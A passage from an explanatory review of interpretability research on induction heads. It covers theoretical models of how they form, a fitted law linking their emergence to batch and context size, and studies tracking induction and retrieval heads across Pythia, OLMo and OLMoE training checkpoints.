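These closely match the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found by clamping, except that this network carries the previous item forward by design and doesn't have to learn to. The match is reassuring because one result comes from an experiment and the other from a proof about a different architecture.

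To test whether the other 16 multipliers help the induction head form, even if they end up small, the researchers held them at zero and trained only the three. The induction head formed in almost the same way, and slightly sooner, so in this network it doesn't grow out of some other mechanism.

They then worked out how long each of the three takes to reach one half, for the case where the question is always about the last pair:

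1. *γ* comes first, after a time proportional to *N*. Before any learning, both layers attend evenly to everything, so the second layer returns an average of all the items and labels. The correct label is in that average with a weight of about 1/(2*N*), which is enough to make the output layer start using it.
2. *β* comes second, after a time proportional to *N*². Its signal is weak for two reasons, because the first layer has barely marked which item belongs to which label and the second layer's attention is still spread thinly.
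3. *α* comes last but soon after *β*, because by then everything else is ready to use the information it provides.

For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs makes the induction head take about four times as long to form. Networks trained on contexts of different lengths followed the predicted curve. For language models, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports a simple formula that also includes the batch size.

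This result may not apply directly to language models, because the steps can happen in a different order. Here the previous-token step comes last, but in the small language model described earlier, previous-token heads started to develop about 2,000 training steps before prefix matching improved. This is probably because previous-token heads have other uses in a language model, so they can form before the rest of the circuit. In the task that Muşat and colleagues chose, they are useful only as part of the circuit. A language model may therefore form part of the circuit early, and the wait for induction heads might not grow with the square of the context length.

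The timing proof also assumes that the vectors for different items and labels don't overlap at all. In text, tokens with related meanings have similar vectors, so the symmetry behind the 19 dimensions doesn't hold.

### Exponential growth that the loss hides

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, look at a model that has something else to learn alongside induction. Its target has two parts. One is the output of an induction head. The other is simply the token two places before the current one, which they call a 4-gram component because it uses a fixed window of the last three tokens to predict a fourth. The model has two layers and only six trainable parameters. The researchers train the first layer until it attends perfectly to the previous token, then freeze it and train the second. They prove that this second stage has four phases:

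1. The model learns at least 99% of the 4-gram component and almost none of the induction component.
2. The induction component hardly improves for a long time.
3. The induction component then improves quickly.
4. The remaining errors in both components shrink towards zero.

They find two causes for the wait. The first is that matching depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight. Both start at some tiny value *σ*, and each can grow only in proportion to the other, so the two grow exponentially. Attention based on position depends on a single parameter, which grows steadily from the start. The second cause is that the induction component contributes much less to the loss, especially in long sequences. The length of the plateau is proportional to

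(1 + *r*)² · *L* · ln(1/*σ*) / *w*²

Here *L* is the length of the sequence, *r* is the weight of the 4-gram component relative to the induction component, and *w* measures how sharply the target induction head picks out its match. Raising *r* from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long. Reducing the starting weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles it, because weights that grow exponentially take as long to grow from 0.0001 to 0.01 as from 0.01 to 1.

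During the plateau, the query and key weights grow at a steady percentage rate but are still too small to affect the loss. Anyone tracking these weights would therefore know a change was coming before it appeared in the loss.

Wang and colleagues find a plateau proportional to the length of the context, whereas Muşat and colleagues find a wait proportional to its square. The two results are probably compatible, because the first layer in Wang and colleagues' analysis is already perfect, which removes one of the two reasons why *β* gets such a weak signal. The plateau remains even then, as it did in the clamping experiments.

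Training the layers one after the other makes the mathematics possible, but it removes the interaction between them that Singh, Edelman, Muşat and their colleagues consider important. The tokens are also single random numbers instead of words. To test whether the behaviour is more general, Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer, with MLPs and both layers learning at once, on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The position weights grew first. The query and key weights followed slowly, and the loss left a plateau as they grew. However, this test tracked only the total size of the weights, so it doesn't show that induction heads ended the plateau.

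The length of the plateau also depends on the training method. In a larger version of the artificial task, plain gradient descent was still on the plateau when the experiment ended. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, got past it after several smaller plateaus. Language models are usually trained with Adam or something similar, so formulas derived for plain gradient flow may overestimate how long their plateaus last.

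### A sudden change as the data grows

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, ask whether the change is a phase transition in the strict sense used in physics. Ice melting is a first-order transition, in which the system jumps from one state to another. In a second-order transition, a new state grows continuously from nothing, starting at a definite point. A crossover is a fast but smooth change with no such point. The researchers point out that a formula for how long a change takes can't distinguish a transition from a crossover.

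They study only the first half of the induction circuit, the head that retrieves the previous token. They call it a "copy head", although the second half of the circuit copies the answer to the output. Their network has a single attention layer and is trained to output the previous token at every position in a random sequence. Training provides the correct answer at every position, and the network can attend to later tokens.

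Instead of following the weights through training, they use Bayesian statistics. They start with a preference for small weights and calculate which attention pattern is most probable once the network has to fit *P* training sequences. Because the task treats all positions alike, the calculation reduces to a mixture of two patterns:

attention = (1 − *s*) · (equal attention to every position) + *s* · (all attention on the previous token)

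When *s* is small, the penalty for larger weights outweighs the accuracy gained by attending slightly more to the previous token, but when *s* is large, the gain can exceed the penalty with enough data. This produces two separate valleys, one near equal attention and one near full attention to the previous token. The second valley deepens as *P* increases, becoming the deeper one at about 300 sequences. The most probable pattern then jumps from the first valley to the second, a first-order transition. The number of sequences required grows roughly as *L* · (ln *L*)², where *L* is the sequence length.

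The softmax is essential for this. Without it, in linear attention, the network first starts attending equally to all positions, in a second-order transition. (The derivation puts this transition at about 23 sequences, but the description of the experiments puts it at about 100.) Attention to the previous token then takes over gradually, in a crossover. Networks trained with Adam closely followed the predictions for both kinds of attention, although for linear attention the researchers report only the runs that reached the best solution.

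Lavie and colleagues conclude that with softmax attention, observable quantities give no warning of the transition. Wang and colleagues find that weights grow throughout the plateau. Both findings can be true because the two analyses vary different things. Lavie and colleagues compare separate networks, each trained to the end on a different amount of data. Wang and colleagues follow one network through training, and its weights can't jump, however abrupt the loss curve looks. A single run could therefore show warning signs even if a comparison of separate networks shows none, and some researchers look for these signs in the shape of the loss landscape.

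For the same reason, the theory doesn't directly explain the phase change in a language model. A large model usually sees each text once, so data and training time increase together, and it is never trained to convergence on its first few billion tokens. The theory also covers only one head in one layer and leaves out the induction head that would use its output. Lavie and colleagues say a two-layer version is the natural next step, partly because adding the second layer could change the type of transition.

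### From a plateau to a bump

On the artificial tasks, the loss stays flat and then drops, but a language model's loss never goes flat before its induction heads form. It keeps falling because the model is also learning about spelling, grammar and common phrases. Adding the S-shaped drop from an induction circuit to this falling loss gives a curve that steepens for a while and then levels off, which is the bump that Olsson and colleagues saw.

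The missing MLP layers are a more serious gap. Chen, Sheen and colleagues note in *Unveiling Induction Heads* that most theoretical work explains only how attention contributes to in-context learning, not how the other components do. MLPs could make induction heads form sooner by giving them better information to match on. They could also delay induction heads by learning common phrases well enough that copying improves predictions less, much as counting single tokens seems to delay counting pairs. We can't tell from the existing models which effect is larger.

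One experiment on ordinary text resembles clamping. Smeared keys perform the function of a previous-token head, and the two-layer model that had them gained in-context learning earlier, as the product of factors predicts when one factor is already in place. The resemblance is only approximate, because the model still had to learn how much to smear its keys and the experiment did not intervene on matching or copying.

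Clamping those two parts in a language model would be a stronger test. Singh and colleagues estimate that each step of a clamped run takes about three times as much compute as measuring an existing checkpoint, but clamped networks also learn in far fewer steps. The difficulty is that researchers would first have to define perfect matching for ordinary text. In "A 0 B 1 A", an induction head has only one right place to look, but in ordinary text the same word may have occurred ten times with ten different continuations.

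## What determines when induction heads form?

The formulas for how long induction heads take to form come from artificial tasks. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) measured this time on ordinary web text. Batch size (the number of texts the model processes in each training step) and context size (the number of tokens in each text) predict it fairly well, while model size makes no detectable difference.

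### A law fitted to 35 models

The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 50 million, 125 million and 350 million parameters, which have 2, 12 and 24 layers. Each model saw one billion tokens of English web text. For the smallest model, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 at a context size of 1,024, and the context size from 4 to 2,048 at a batch size of 16. They added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, because they knew of no other open family with early enough checkpoints. (The first OLMo checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens.)

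At each checkpoint, they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. This score stays near zero at first, rises abruptly and then levels off. They fitted three connected straight lines to the curve and took the first joint, where the flat line meets the rising one, as the emergence point. This point therefore marks when the heads start to form.

If *U* is the number of steps before emergence, *B* the batch size and *C* the context size, the regression is

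ln *U* = 13.26 − 0.37 · ln *B* − 0.62 · ln *C*

Each step processes *B* · *C* tokens. Multiplying *U* by *B* · *C* gives the number of tokens at emergence:

*N* ≈ *e*^13.26 · *B*^0.63 · *C*^0.38

Pythia uses a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048. Multiplying the constant *e*^13.26 (about 574,000) by 1,024^0.63 (about 79) and 2,048^0.38 (about 18) gives about 0.8 billion, so induction heads should start to form after about that many tokens. At 2.1 million tokens per step, that is around step 390.

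The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the law's accuracy, because both counts contain the factor *B* · *C*, which varies about 4,000-fold across the models. A harder test is to predict the number of *steps* for models left out of the fit. On this test, the law explains between 77% and 93% of the variance, depending on which models are left out, which is still good for a formula with two inputs.

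### Fewer steps but more tokens

When the batch size doubles, induction heads form after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. When the context size doubles, they form after 35% fewer steps but 30% more tokens.

Doubling the batch size seems to reduce the number of steps before induction heads form, but by less than half, so neither the number of steps nor the total number of tokens seems to determine the timing alone. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of which way to move the weights, so each step achieves more, but not twice as much.

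On this evidence, there is no single number of training tokens at which induction heads form, although Chen and colleagues describe them as forming once training reaches a critical number. This helps explain why published timings differ so much. An earlier study by Aoyama and Wilcox, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), found that the timing changes with the batch size and reported emergence anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens.

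Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three random seeds each to see how much the timing varies by chance. The standard deviation across seeds was at most about 16%. The table compares the averages with the law.

| Batch size | Context size | Steps predicted | Steps observed | Tokens observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
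| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The law fits the broad pattern, but the observed effects weaken at the top of each range. It predicts 35% fewer steps when the context grows from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, and 40% fewer when the batch size grows from 128 to 512. The observed reductions were 11% and 16%. (The last two rows are less precise because the checkpoints are 100 million tokens apart after the first 100 million.) A power law can't capture this weakening, so it will probably predict emergence too early for training runs with much larger batches or contexts.

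Two sets of models that weren't used to fit the law formed induction heads later than it predicts. Anthropic's full-scale models used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step, or a batch size of 128. For these models, the law predicts the phase change at 0.37 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues put it at 2.5 to 5 billion. Part of the gap may come from the learning rate, which isn't in the formula. Anthropic raised it gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens in its small models, whereas Aoyama and colleagues raised it over the first 1% of training.

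The other case is the 14-million-parameter Pythia model that Chen and colleagues retrained. It has the same batch and context size as the larger Pythia models, but its main induction head formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000 rather than near step 390. The comparison is rough because they tracked a single head and used a different score. Still, the later formation may mean that model size affects when induction heads form below 50 million parameters.

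### How much repetition does it take?

Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. More than 95% of texts that short contain no repeated pair of tokens.

Longer contexts contain more repetition, but they also give the model more tokens per step. To separate these effects, the researchers kept the batch and context sizes fixed and selected 64-token stretches of natural text so that a chosen share contained at least one repeated pair. No induction heads formed when that share was only 30%. Above that, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and end higher, but didn't clearly change when the rise began. The correlation between repetition and the start of the rise was −0.64, which with so few settings could be chance or a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Chen and colleagues made heads form sooner by repeating the most repetitive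 texts, which gives some support to a real effect.

A finer experiment measured repetition in two ways:

- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same text.
- **Reliability** is how often such a token has the same successor as before.

Frequency measures how often an induction head could act, and reliability measures how often it would be right when it did. In "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept", three of the ten words are repeats ("the" twice and "cat" once), so the frequency is 0.3. Only one of the three, the last "the", is followed by a word that also followed it earlier, so the reliability is one third.

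The researchers generated texts from the pair statistics of natural English, imposed chosen values of frequency and reliability on the second half of each text, and trained 60 models, one for each combination. A formula fitted to the results puts the boundary between forming and not forming induction heads at

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^−0.378

| Frequency | Reliability required |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
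| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Reliability matters more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads form when the frequency is 0.1 and the reliability is 0.9, but not when the values are swapped, even though 9% of the tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because a head that always copies would be wrong nine times out of ten when the reliability is 0.1, and each confident mistake raises the loss.

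However, the formula's thresholds don't hold for natural text. In 64-token stretches of the web text used for training, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on these stretches form induction heads. In 2,048-token stretches, the text's reliability is 0.17, still slightly below the required 0.20.

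The averages probably hide important differences between tokens. In the generated texts, every token has the same reliability, and Aoyama and colleagues say they don't know whether this is realistic. In English, almost anything can follow "the", but the first piece of "Dursley" is nearly always followed by the second. A head could learn to copy after tokens like the first piece of "Dursley" and do little after tokens like "the". So the experiment shows that both kinds of repetition matter, but a developer can't use the formula to determine whether a real dataset is repetitive enough for induction heads to form.

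### Made-up languages

Other features of language besides repetition could also favour induction heads. In a third experiment, the researchers built nine artificial languages of 10,000 tokens, each defined by a table of probabilities for which token follows which. They varied whether a token affects the next one, whether tokens fall into categories with similar successors (roughly like nouns and verbs), and how common each token is. In some of these languages, token frequencies followed Zipf's law, as in English, where a few words are very common and most are rare.

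No language produced induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 0.1, but every language in which tokens affect their successors did when both were 0.9. The other features made a difference only near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, where only the language most like English, with dependent tokens, categories and a Zipfian distribution, produced induction heads.

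In the very repetitive languages whose tokens don't affect which token comes next, no head had a high prefix-matching score, but some heads raised the probability of the right token and the models could complete repeated pairs. This result remains unexplained. The models may copy in another way. The prefix-matching score alone would miss this kind of copying, which is a reason to use several measures to find when copying begins.

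### Do longer contexts help or hurt?

The law predicts that induction heads form in fewer steps when contexts are longer. The theory predicts the opposite, since Muşat and colleagues proved that the time they take to form grows with the square of the context length. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in experiments in *The emergence of sparse attention*. They trained small transformers with MLPs on lists of paired tokens, each list followed by a question about one of the pairs. The time before the models began to answer correctly grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long.

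Part of the conflict comes from the choice of units. When training is measured in tokens, longer contexts delay emergence in language models too, since *N* grows with *C*^0.38. Muşat and colleagues also assume that every step uses the average over all possible data, which removes the noise. Their theory therefore leaves out one of the main benefits of a longer context, which is that the extra tokens make each step more accurate.

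A larger difference is that extra length adds opportunities to learn in natural text but not in the artificial tasks. Each artificial sequence has one question however long it is, so adding pairs only adds more wrong places to look. In natural text, the model predicts every token, and longer texts repeat themselves more. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, a 64-token text has on average fewer than one token that completes a repeated pair, while a 1,024-token text has about 65, judging by the average frequency and reliability at each length.

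In Zucchet and colleagues' simplified model, as in Muşat and colleagues' network, attention starts out spread evenly, so the one relevant token among *T* gets a share of 1/*T*. If the relevant token appears *R* times, its share is *R*/*T*, and the wait becomes proportional to *T*/*R*. Doubling the length of a text then causes no delay if the number of useful repetitions also doubles. On the task with pairs, repeating the relevant item in the context made learning up to four times faster, but with too much repetition the models learned shortcuts, such as giving the most frequent answer.

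Aoyama and colleagues reconcile the results in a similar way. A longer context gives the model more tokens per step and more repetition, but it also makes the right token harder to find. In their models, the benefits mostly outweigh this difficulty. The law implies that doubling the context while halving the batch, which keeps the tokens per step the same, would cut the number of steps before induction heads form by about 16%. But that figure comes from the difference between two uncertain exponents, and with the exponents from the three-seed runs the reduction is only about 8%.

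The benefits of longer contexts may also have a limit. In one set of runs, with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, induction heads seemed to form later again at the largest context lengths. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the extra difficulty of finding the right token outweighs the benefits there, but they say they can't yet tell whether that explains the delay or whether the reversal is systematic. If the reversal is systematic, the theory and the law may each be right for a different range of context lengths.

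A direct test would hold the number of tokens per step fixed, lengthen the context, and count the loss on only one repeated pair per text. If the account is right, longer contexts should delay induction heads in natural text too.

### Earlier isn't always better

Models whose induction heads form earlier do not always end up with a lower loss. The researchers compared final losses on 64-token stretches of text, so that models trained with long contexts had no advantage. At a context size of 1,024, increasing the batch size from 4 to 64 made induction heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, the final loss rose again. Varying the context size produced a similar V-shaped curve.

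They suggest that predicting when induction heads emerge could therefore help developers choose their settings. But the heads may have little to do with the V. Every model trained on a billion tokens, so a larger batch meant fewer steps, about 61,000 with a batch of 16 but only 1,900 with a batch of 512. Larger batches make each step less noisy, but at some point this no longer makes up for having fewer steps. With a batch of 512, the heads don't start to form until about 43% of the way through training, compared with 5% for a batch of 16. So heads can emerge at an early step and still leave the model few steps to train. A developer could also find the best batch size by measuring the loss directly.

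### What does it mean that size doesn't matter?

When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the regression, its estimated effect on the number of steps was close to zero. But the 95% confidence interval is wide enough that going from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters could halve the number of steps or nearly double it. They describe this range of model sizes as more than three orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 140, which is a little over two.

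The evidence from the largest models is also coarse. All the models above 350 million parameters are Pythia models with the same batch and context size. Their public checkpoints closest to step 390 are at steps 256 and 512, so differences within that gap would be hard to see.

Still, model size is unlikely to have a large effect. This is somewhat surprising, because extra attention heads sped up learning in Singh and colleagues' small networks, and the 350-million-parameter model has 384 heads while the 50-million-parameter model has 16. Perhaps 16 heads are already enough to get that benefit, and the data and training settings determine how much longer induction heads take to form.

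This strengthens the extrapolation from small models in one respect, because the timing is another measurement that doesn't seem to change with model size. If a two-layer model and a model with dozens of layers start to form induction heads at about the same step, researchers can also test a change to the data or the schedule in the small one, using less compute, and expect a similar shift in the large one.

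But when induction heads form is weak evidence of what they do afterwards. Models of every size learn from the same text, so copying could begin to improve their predictions at the same point, even if the larger models later relied on other mechanisms. The emergence point also depends only on the head with the highest score. A model with one induction head could therefore have the same emergence point as a model with fifty. A model that uses its induction heads for most of its in-context learning could also have the same emergence point as one that uses them only to repeat names. For Pythia, the law predicts emergence at around step 390 of 143,000, which leaves more than 99% of training for the heads' role to change.

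## Do larger open models develop in the same way?

A few groups publish checkpoints of their models from the whole training run, so anyone can study how induction heads change after they form. These models are larger than most of the networks used to study how induction heads form, and they train for much longer. The same kinds of heads appear in them and carry out much the same steps, but which individual heads carry out those steps can change during training.

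Pythia has the best public record of training, with 154 checkpoints for each model size over 300 billion tokens. The checkpoints were saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so there is no checkpoint between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, when much of the induction circuit forms. Public checkpoints for other model families start later, after 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and after 20 billion for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on any one token.

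### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuits behind four simple tasks at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One was the "Mary" task from the work on GPT-2 Small, where the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In the other three, it has to choose a pronoun that fits a name, a verb that agrees with its subject, or an end year later than the start year of a war.

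Their method compares an ordinary prompt with a corrupted one. For the "Mary" task, the corrupted prompt changes who gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". The method then has three steps:

1. Treat every route from one attention head or MLP layer to a later one as an "edge", and estimate how much the answer would change if that edge carried the activations from the corrupted prompt. Testing each edge separately would take too long, so the researchers estimate all of them together from gradients.
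2. Rank the edges by the size of this estimate.
3. Keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance when every other edge carries corrupted activations.

They then scored the attention heads in each circuit for known behaviours. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models learned the years task immediately afterwards. Name movers, which copy the right name, appeared at 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the "Mary" task.

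The close match between heads and abilities results partly from the method. The researchers scored only heads that belonged to a circuit, and they note that a circuit means little before the model can do the task. The method could therefore miss a head that formed earlier, while the model still failed the task.

The timing was similar across model sizes, and above a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks faster. On the "Mary" task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn patterns in order of how often the patterns are useful. All Pythia models train on the same dataset, so they would learn the same things at about the same time. If this is right, the shared timing reflects Pythia's data as much as it reflects transformers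 in general.

### The same steps with different heads

Heads can lose their function without the model getting worse at the task. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence such as "Thursday, Friday", faded near the end of training, just as another head began doing the same thing.

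To find out whether the method of solving the task changes too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the "Mary" circuit in the finished 160-million-parameter model. Induction heads detect that a name has occurred twice. "Inhibition" heads use this to steer the name movers away from that name, and the name movers copy the other one. Copy-suppression heads also lower the probability of the repeated name.

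The researchers then measured each link in this chain. For the link from the inhibition heads to the name movers, for example, they calculated what share of the effect that all earlier heads have on the answer through the name movers comes from inhibition heads. They identified the heads again at each checkpoint, so the share can stay high even if one head replaces another. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly level for the rest of training, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last link in the chain. The same was true of the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

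However, the first link combines induction heads with duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. The 160-million-parameter model doesn't use duplicate-token heads here, but the larger models do. A model could therefore shift this step from one kind of head to the other without changing the measured share. The measurements show that the general plan is stable but are too coarse to show that every step works the same way.

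Larger models also use bigger circuits, because more heads take on the same role. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in a circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. The set of components in a circuit was usually more stable in larger models, although the pronoun circuit still changed considerably late in training.

### The previous-token head comes first

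Induction heads are only one part of these circuits. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) tracked the induction circuit itself through 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M. Between steps 512 and 1,000, the score for attending to the previous token rose from 0.37 to 0.95 in both models. Prefix matching and the ability to copy repeated random tokens followed. All three changes happened between about 1 and 4 billion tokens of training.

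The small language model described earlier developed in the same order, unlike the simplified network that Muşat and colleagues analysed.

Li also found good evidence that the two kinds of heads work together as they do in a two-layer model. For three induction heads in Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers and MLPs, Li used the weights to measure how strongly the head reads from each attention head in the earlier layers, much as Elhage and colleagues had done. The same previous-token head, in layer 5, ranked first every time, out of 128, 160 and 176 candidates.

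An intervention supports this. Pythia and Llama models encode position by rotating parts of the queries and keys, which lets a head distinguish the token before the current one from the token after it. Li removed this ability from one head at a time and measured the loss on repeated random tokens.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after changing the most important head | Typical probability of the correct token |
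|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.52 | 2.24 | 59% to 11% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.56 | 1.11 | 57% to 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.91 | 74% to 40% |

The probabilities are geometric means calculated from the losses. In each model, the head with the largest effect was one of the two that attend most strongly to the previous token. Changing most other heads made almost no difference.

This is what K-composition predicts. A circuit based on pointer arithmetic wouldn't need a previous-token head, so damaging one should have had little effect. But the circuit probably includes more than two heads. Even 11% is far better than guessing among tens of thousands of tokens, so other heads must contribute. Li didn't trace all the paths between the heads.

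Li had also planned to test whether the future previous-token head could be identified from its weights before it formed. The parts of the circuit developed in the same order in both models, but Li could not predict from this analysis which head would take that role.

### What happens to heads that stop doing induction?

Xu examined eight to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. In each test sequence of 256 tokens, a random pair "A B" occurs once among filler tokens, and "A" appears again later. A head passes if its attention to "B" is at least 50 times its average attention to other positions.

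In all three models, at least two-thirds of the heads that pass at the end of training already pass within the first 0.3% to 2% of it. These percentages are hard to compare because OLMo 1B trained on ten times as many tokens as Pythia, and OLMoE trained on even more. OLMo 1B reached this point after about 10 billion tokens, Pythia after about 6 billion and OLMoE after about 41 billion.

But many of the heads that pass early don't pass at the end. Xu measures the overlap between the early and final circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in either. It was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 for OLMoE.

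Pythia and OLMo have the same overlap, but their circuits changed differently. OLMo's circuit grew without losing any of its first heads, so one early head and two later ones would give an overlap of 1/3. Pythia's circuit did lose heads, and its figures fit a change from five heads to three with two in common, which gives 2/6. The circuits are so small that a single head near the threshold can noticeably change the result. The last head to join OLMo's circuit reached only 56 times the baseline.

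Some changes were much too large to be borderline cases, though. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1. To find out whether heads like these still contribute, Xu removed them and measured accuracy at predicting "B":

| Heads removed | What the heads do at the end of training | Change in accuracy when the circuit forms | Change in accuracy at the end |
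|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all dropouts | Attend mostly to the first token | −10.2 points | +0.3 |
| OLMoE, all dropouts | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, one dropout | Attends mostly to the first token | Not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, one dropout | Attends to the earlier copy of "A" | Not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, late recruits | Induction | −1.7 | −4.3 |

An attention sink is a head that attends mostly to the first token, whatever that token is. Removing former induction heads that had become sinks made no more difference than removing random heads from the same layers. But removing the one that had become a duplicate-token head still hurt induction. Removing another OLMoE head, which had always attended to earlier copies of the current token and had never passed the induction test, also hurt induction, by 3.2 points.

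A head can therefore stop looking like an induction head and still contribute to induction. Xu describes finding the earlier copy as a normal step of the circuit, but K-composition doesn't require this step, because the induction head can attend directly to the token after the copy. The duplicate-token heads might supply a position for pointer arithmetic or change how later heads represent "A", as some first-layer heads do in two-layer models. The ablations don't distinguish these possibilities.

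It is also less certain that the sinks have stopped doing induction. With all heads intact, accuracy on this test was only about 4 to 5% at the end of training. It must have been above 10% when the circuits formed, because removing the dropouts at that point lowered it by more than 10 points. A model that gets better at copying ordinary text may get worse on these sequences, where only one token matches and the tokens before it are different.

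Some induction heads respond more strongly when several tokens match. If a head learned to require a longer match, it would have nothing to copy in Xu's test. It might then attend to the first token, as induction heads in small models do when the current token hasn't occurred before. It would look like a sink there but still do induction on repeated phrases. Testing the same heads on long repeated sequences would show whether this happens.

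The study is a single-author preprint with one training run per model. Only in OLMoE did any of the heads that dropped out become duplicate-token heads. The study shows clearly that heads that pass this test early may fail it later, but it is less clear how much of the working circuit has changed.

### One billion tokens or 23 billion?

The same preprint dates induction in OLMo 1B to 23 billion tokens. OLMo processed about as many tokens per step as Pythia, so the emergence law puts the start at a little under one billion. Most of this gap probably comes from how researchers define and observe the date, since estimates differ severalfold even for Pythia alone:

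| Models | Source | What counts as the date | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Emergence law | The best head's prefix-matching score starts to rise | 0.8 billion (predicted) |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | Li | Previous-token attention, then induction, improves sharply | 1 to 4 billion |
| Pythia 70M to 2.8B | Tigges and colleagues | Induction heads appear in task circuits | Soon after 2 billion |
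| Pythia 1B | Xu | At least three heads pass the test | 6 billion |
| OLMoE | Xu | At least three heads pass the test | 20 billion |
| OLMo 1B | Xu | At least three heads pass the test | 23 billion |

Xu dates the circuit to the point when three heads exceed a high threshold. OLMo's final circuit has only three heads, so this date is closer to when the circuit reaches full size than to when it starts to form. By Xu's figures, one of the final heads already passes the threshold at 2 billion tokens and a second at 10 billion.

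The law, by contrast, predicts when attention to the right token starts to rise in a single head. In Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, this attention was 0.2 times the baseline at 0.5 billion tokens, 3.9 times at 1.1 billion and 172 times at 6.3 billion. The rise starts close to where the law predicts, but the head doesn't pass the threshold until a later checkpoint.

The choice of checkpoints also makes the dates later. Xu's main series for Pythia jumps from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens. In a separate check at 2.1 billion, one head had already reached 125 times the baseline, so "6 billion" is only the next checkpoint in the main series. For OLMoE, the first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, and three heads could have passed the test long before then.

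The law could still be wrong about OLMo. It predicts that induction heads form before the first public checkpoint, so the public checkpoints can't confirm or refute it. To test it, someone would have to retrain the model for about its first thousand steps, save the weights every 50 or 100 steps, and apply the same prefix-matching test that the researchers used to fit the law. This would take less than 0.1% of the original training.

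### Large changes much later in training

Sparse early checkpoints make it hard to tell when induction appears, but long public training runs also reveal changes that short experiments would miss. In OLMo 1B, only 7% of the heads were attention sinks after 117 billion tokens, but 70% were after 264 billion, the next checkpoint Xu examined. In all three models Xu studied, heads that became sinks remained sinks.

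*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) reports a sudden change even later in training, in the larger OLMo-2-7B. The paper studies retrieval heads, which copy a particular fact from far back in a text to answer a question. Bayram tests for them by hiding a random five-character passphrase in a long passage and then asking the model for it. A head counts as a retrieval head if, in more than 10% of the samples, it attends most to a position in the passphrase when the answer is due.

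About 100 of the model's 1,024 heads passed this test at each checkpoint from 84 billion tokens to about 2 trillion. The number then rose abruptly and stayed between 300 and 449, apart from one brief dip. Because the first checkpoint already had about 100 retrieval heads, the checkpoints don't show when these heads first formed.

These retrieval heads aren't necessarily induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, while a retrieval head finds the text that answers a question, even if the wording around it is different. One head might do both, but Bayram doesn't claim that the two types are the same.

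The count is also a poor guide to how well the model retrieves. In the finished model, Bayram found only 87 such heads, though the number depends on the test's context lengths and threshold. Removing those 87 cut accuracy at finding the passphrase from 100% to zero, while removing 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect. So a model can retrieve perfectly with far fewer than 300 retrieval heads, and the extra heads in the later checkpoints may have been partly redundant.

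This result comes from one training run, and Bayram notes that the abruptness may depend on that run's data or learning-rate schedule. Still, the result suggests that the early phase change may not be the last sudden development in how a model uses its context. The in-context learning score would probably not detect the later change, because it covers only the first 500 tokens and Bayram's shortest passages have about 1,000.

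### How much does a matching circuit prove?

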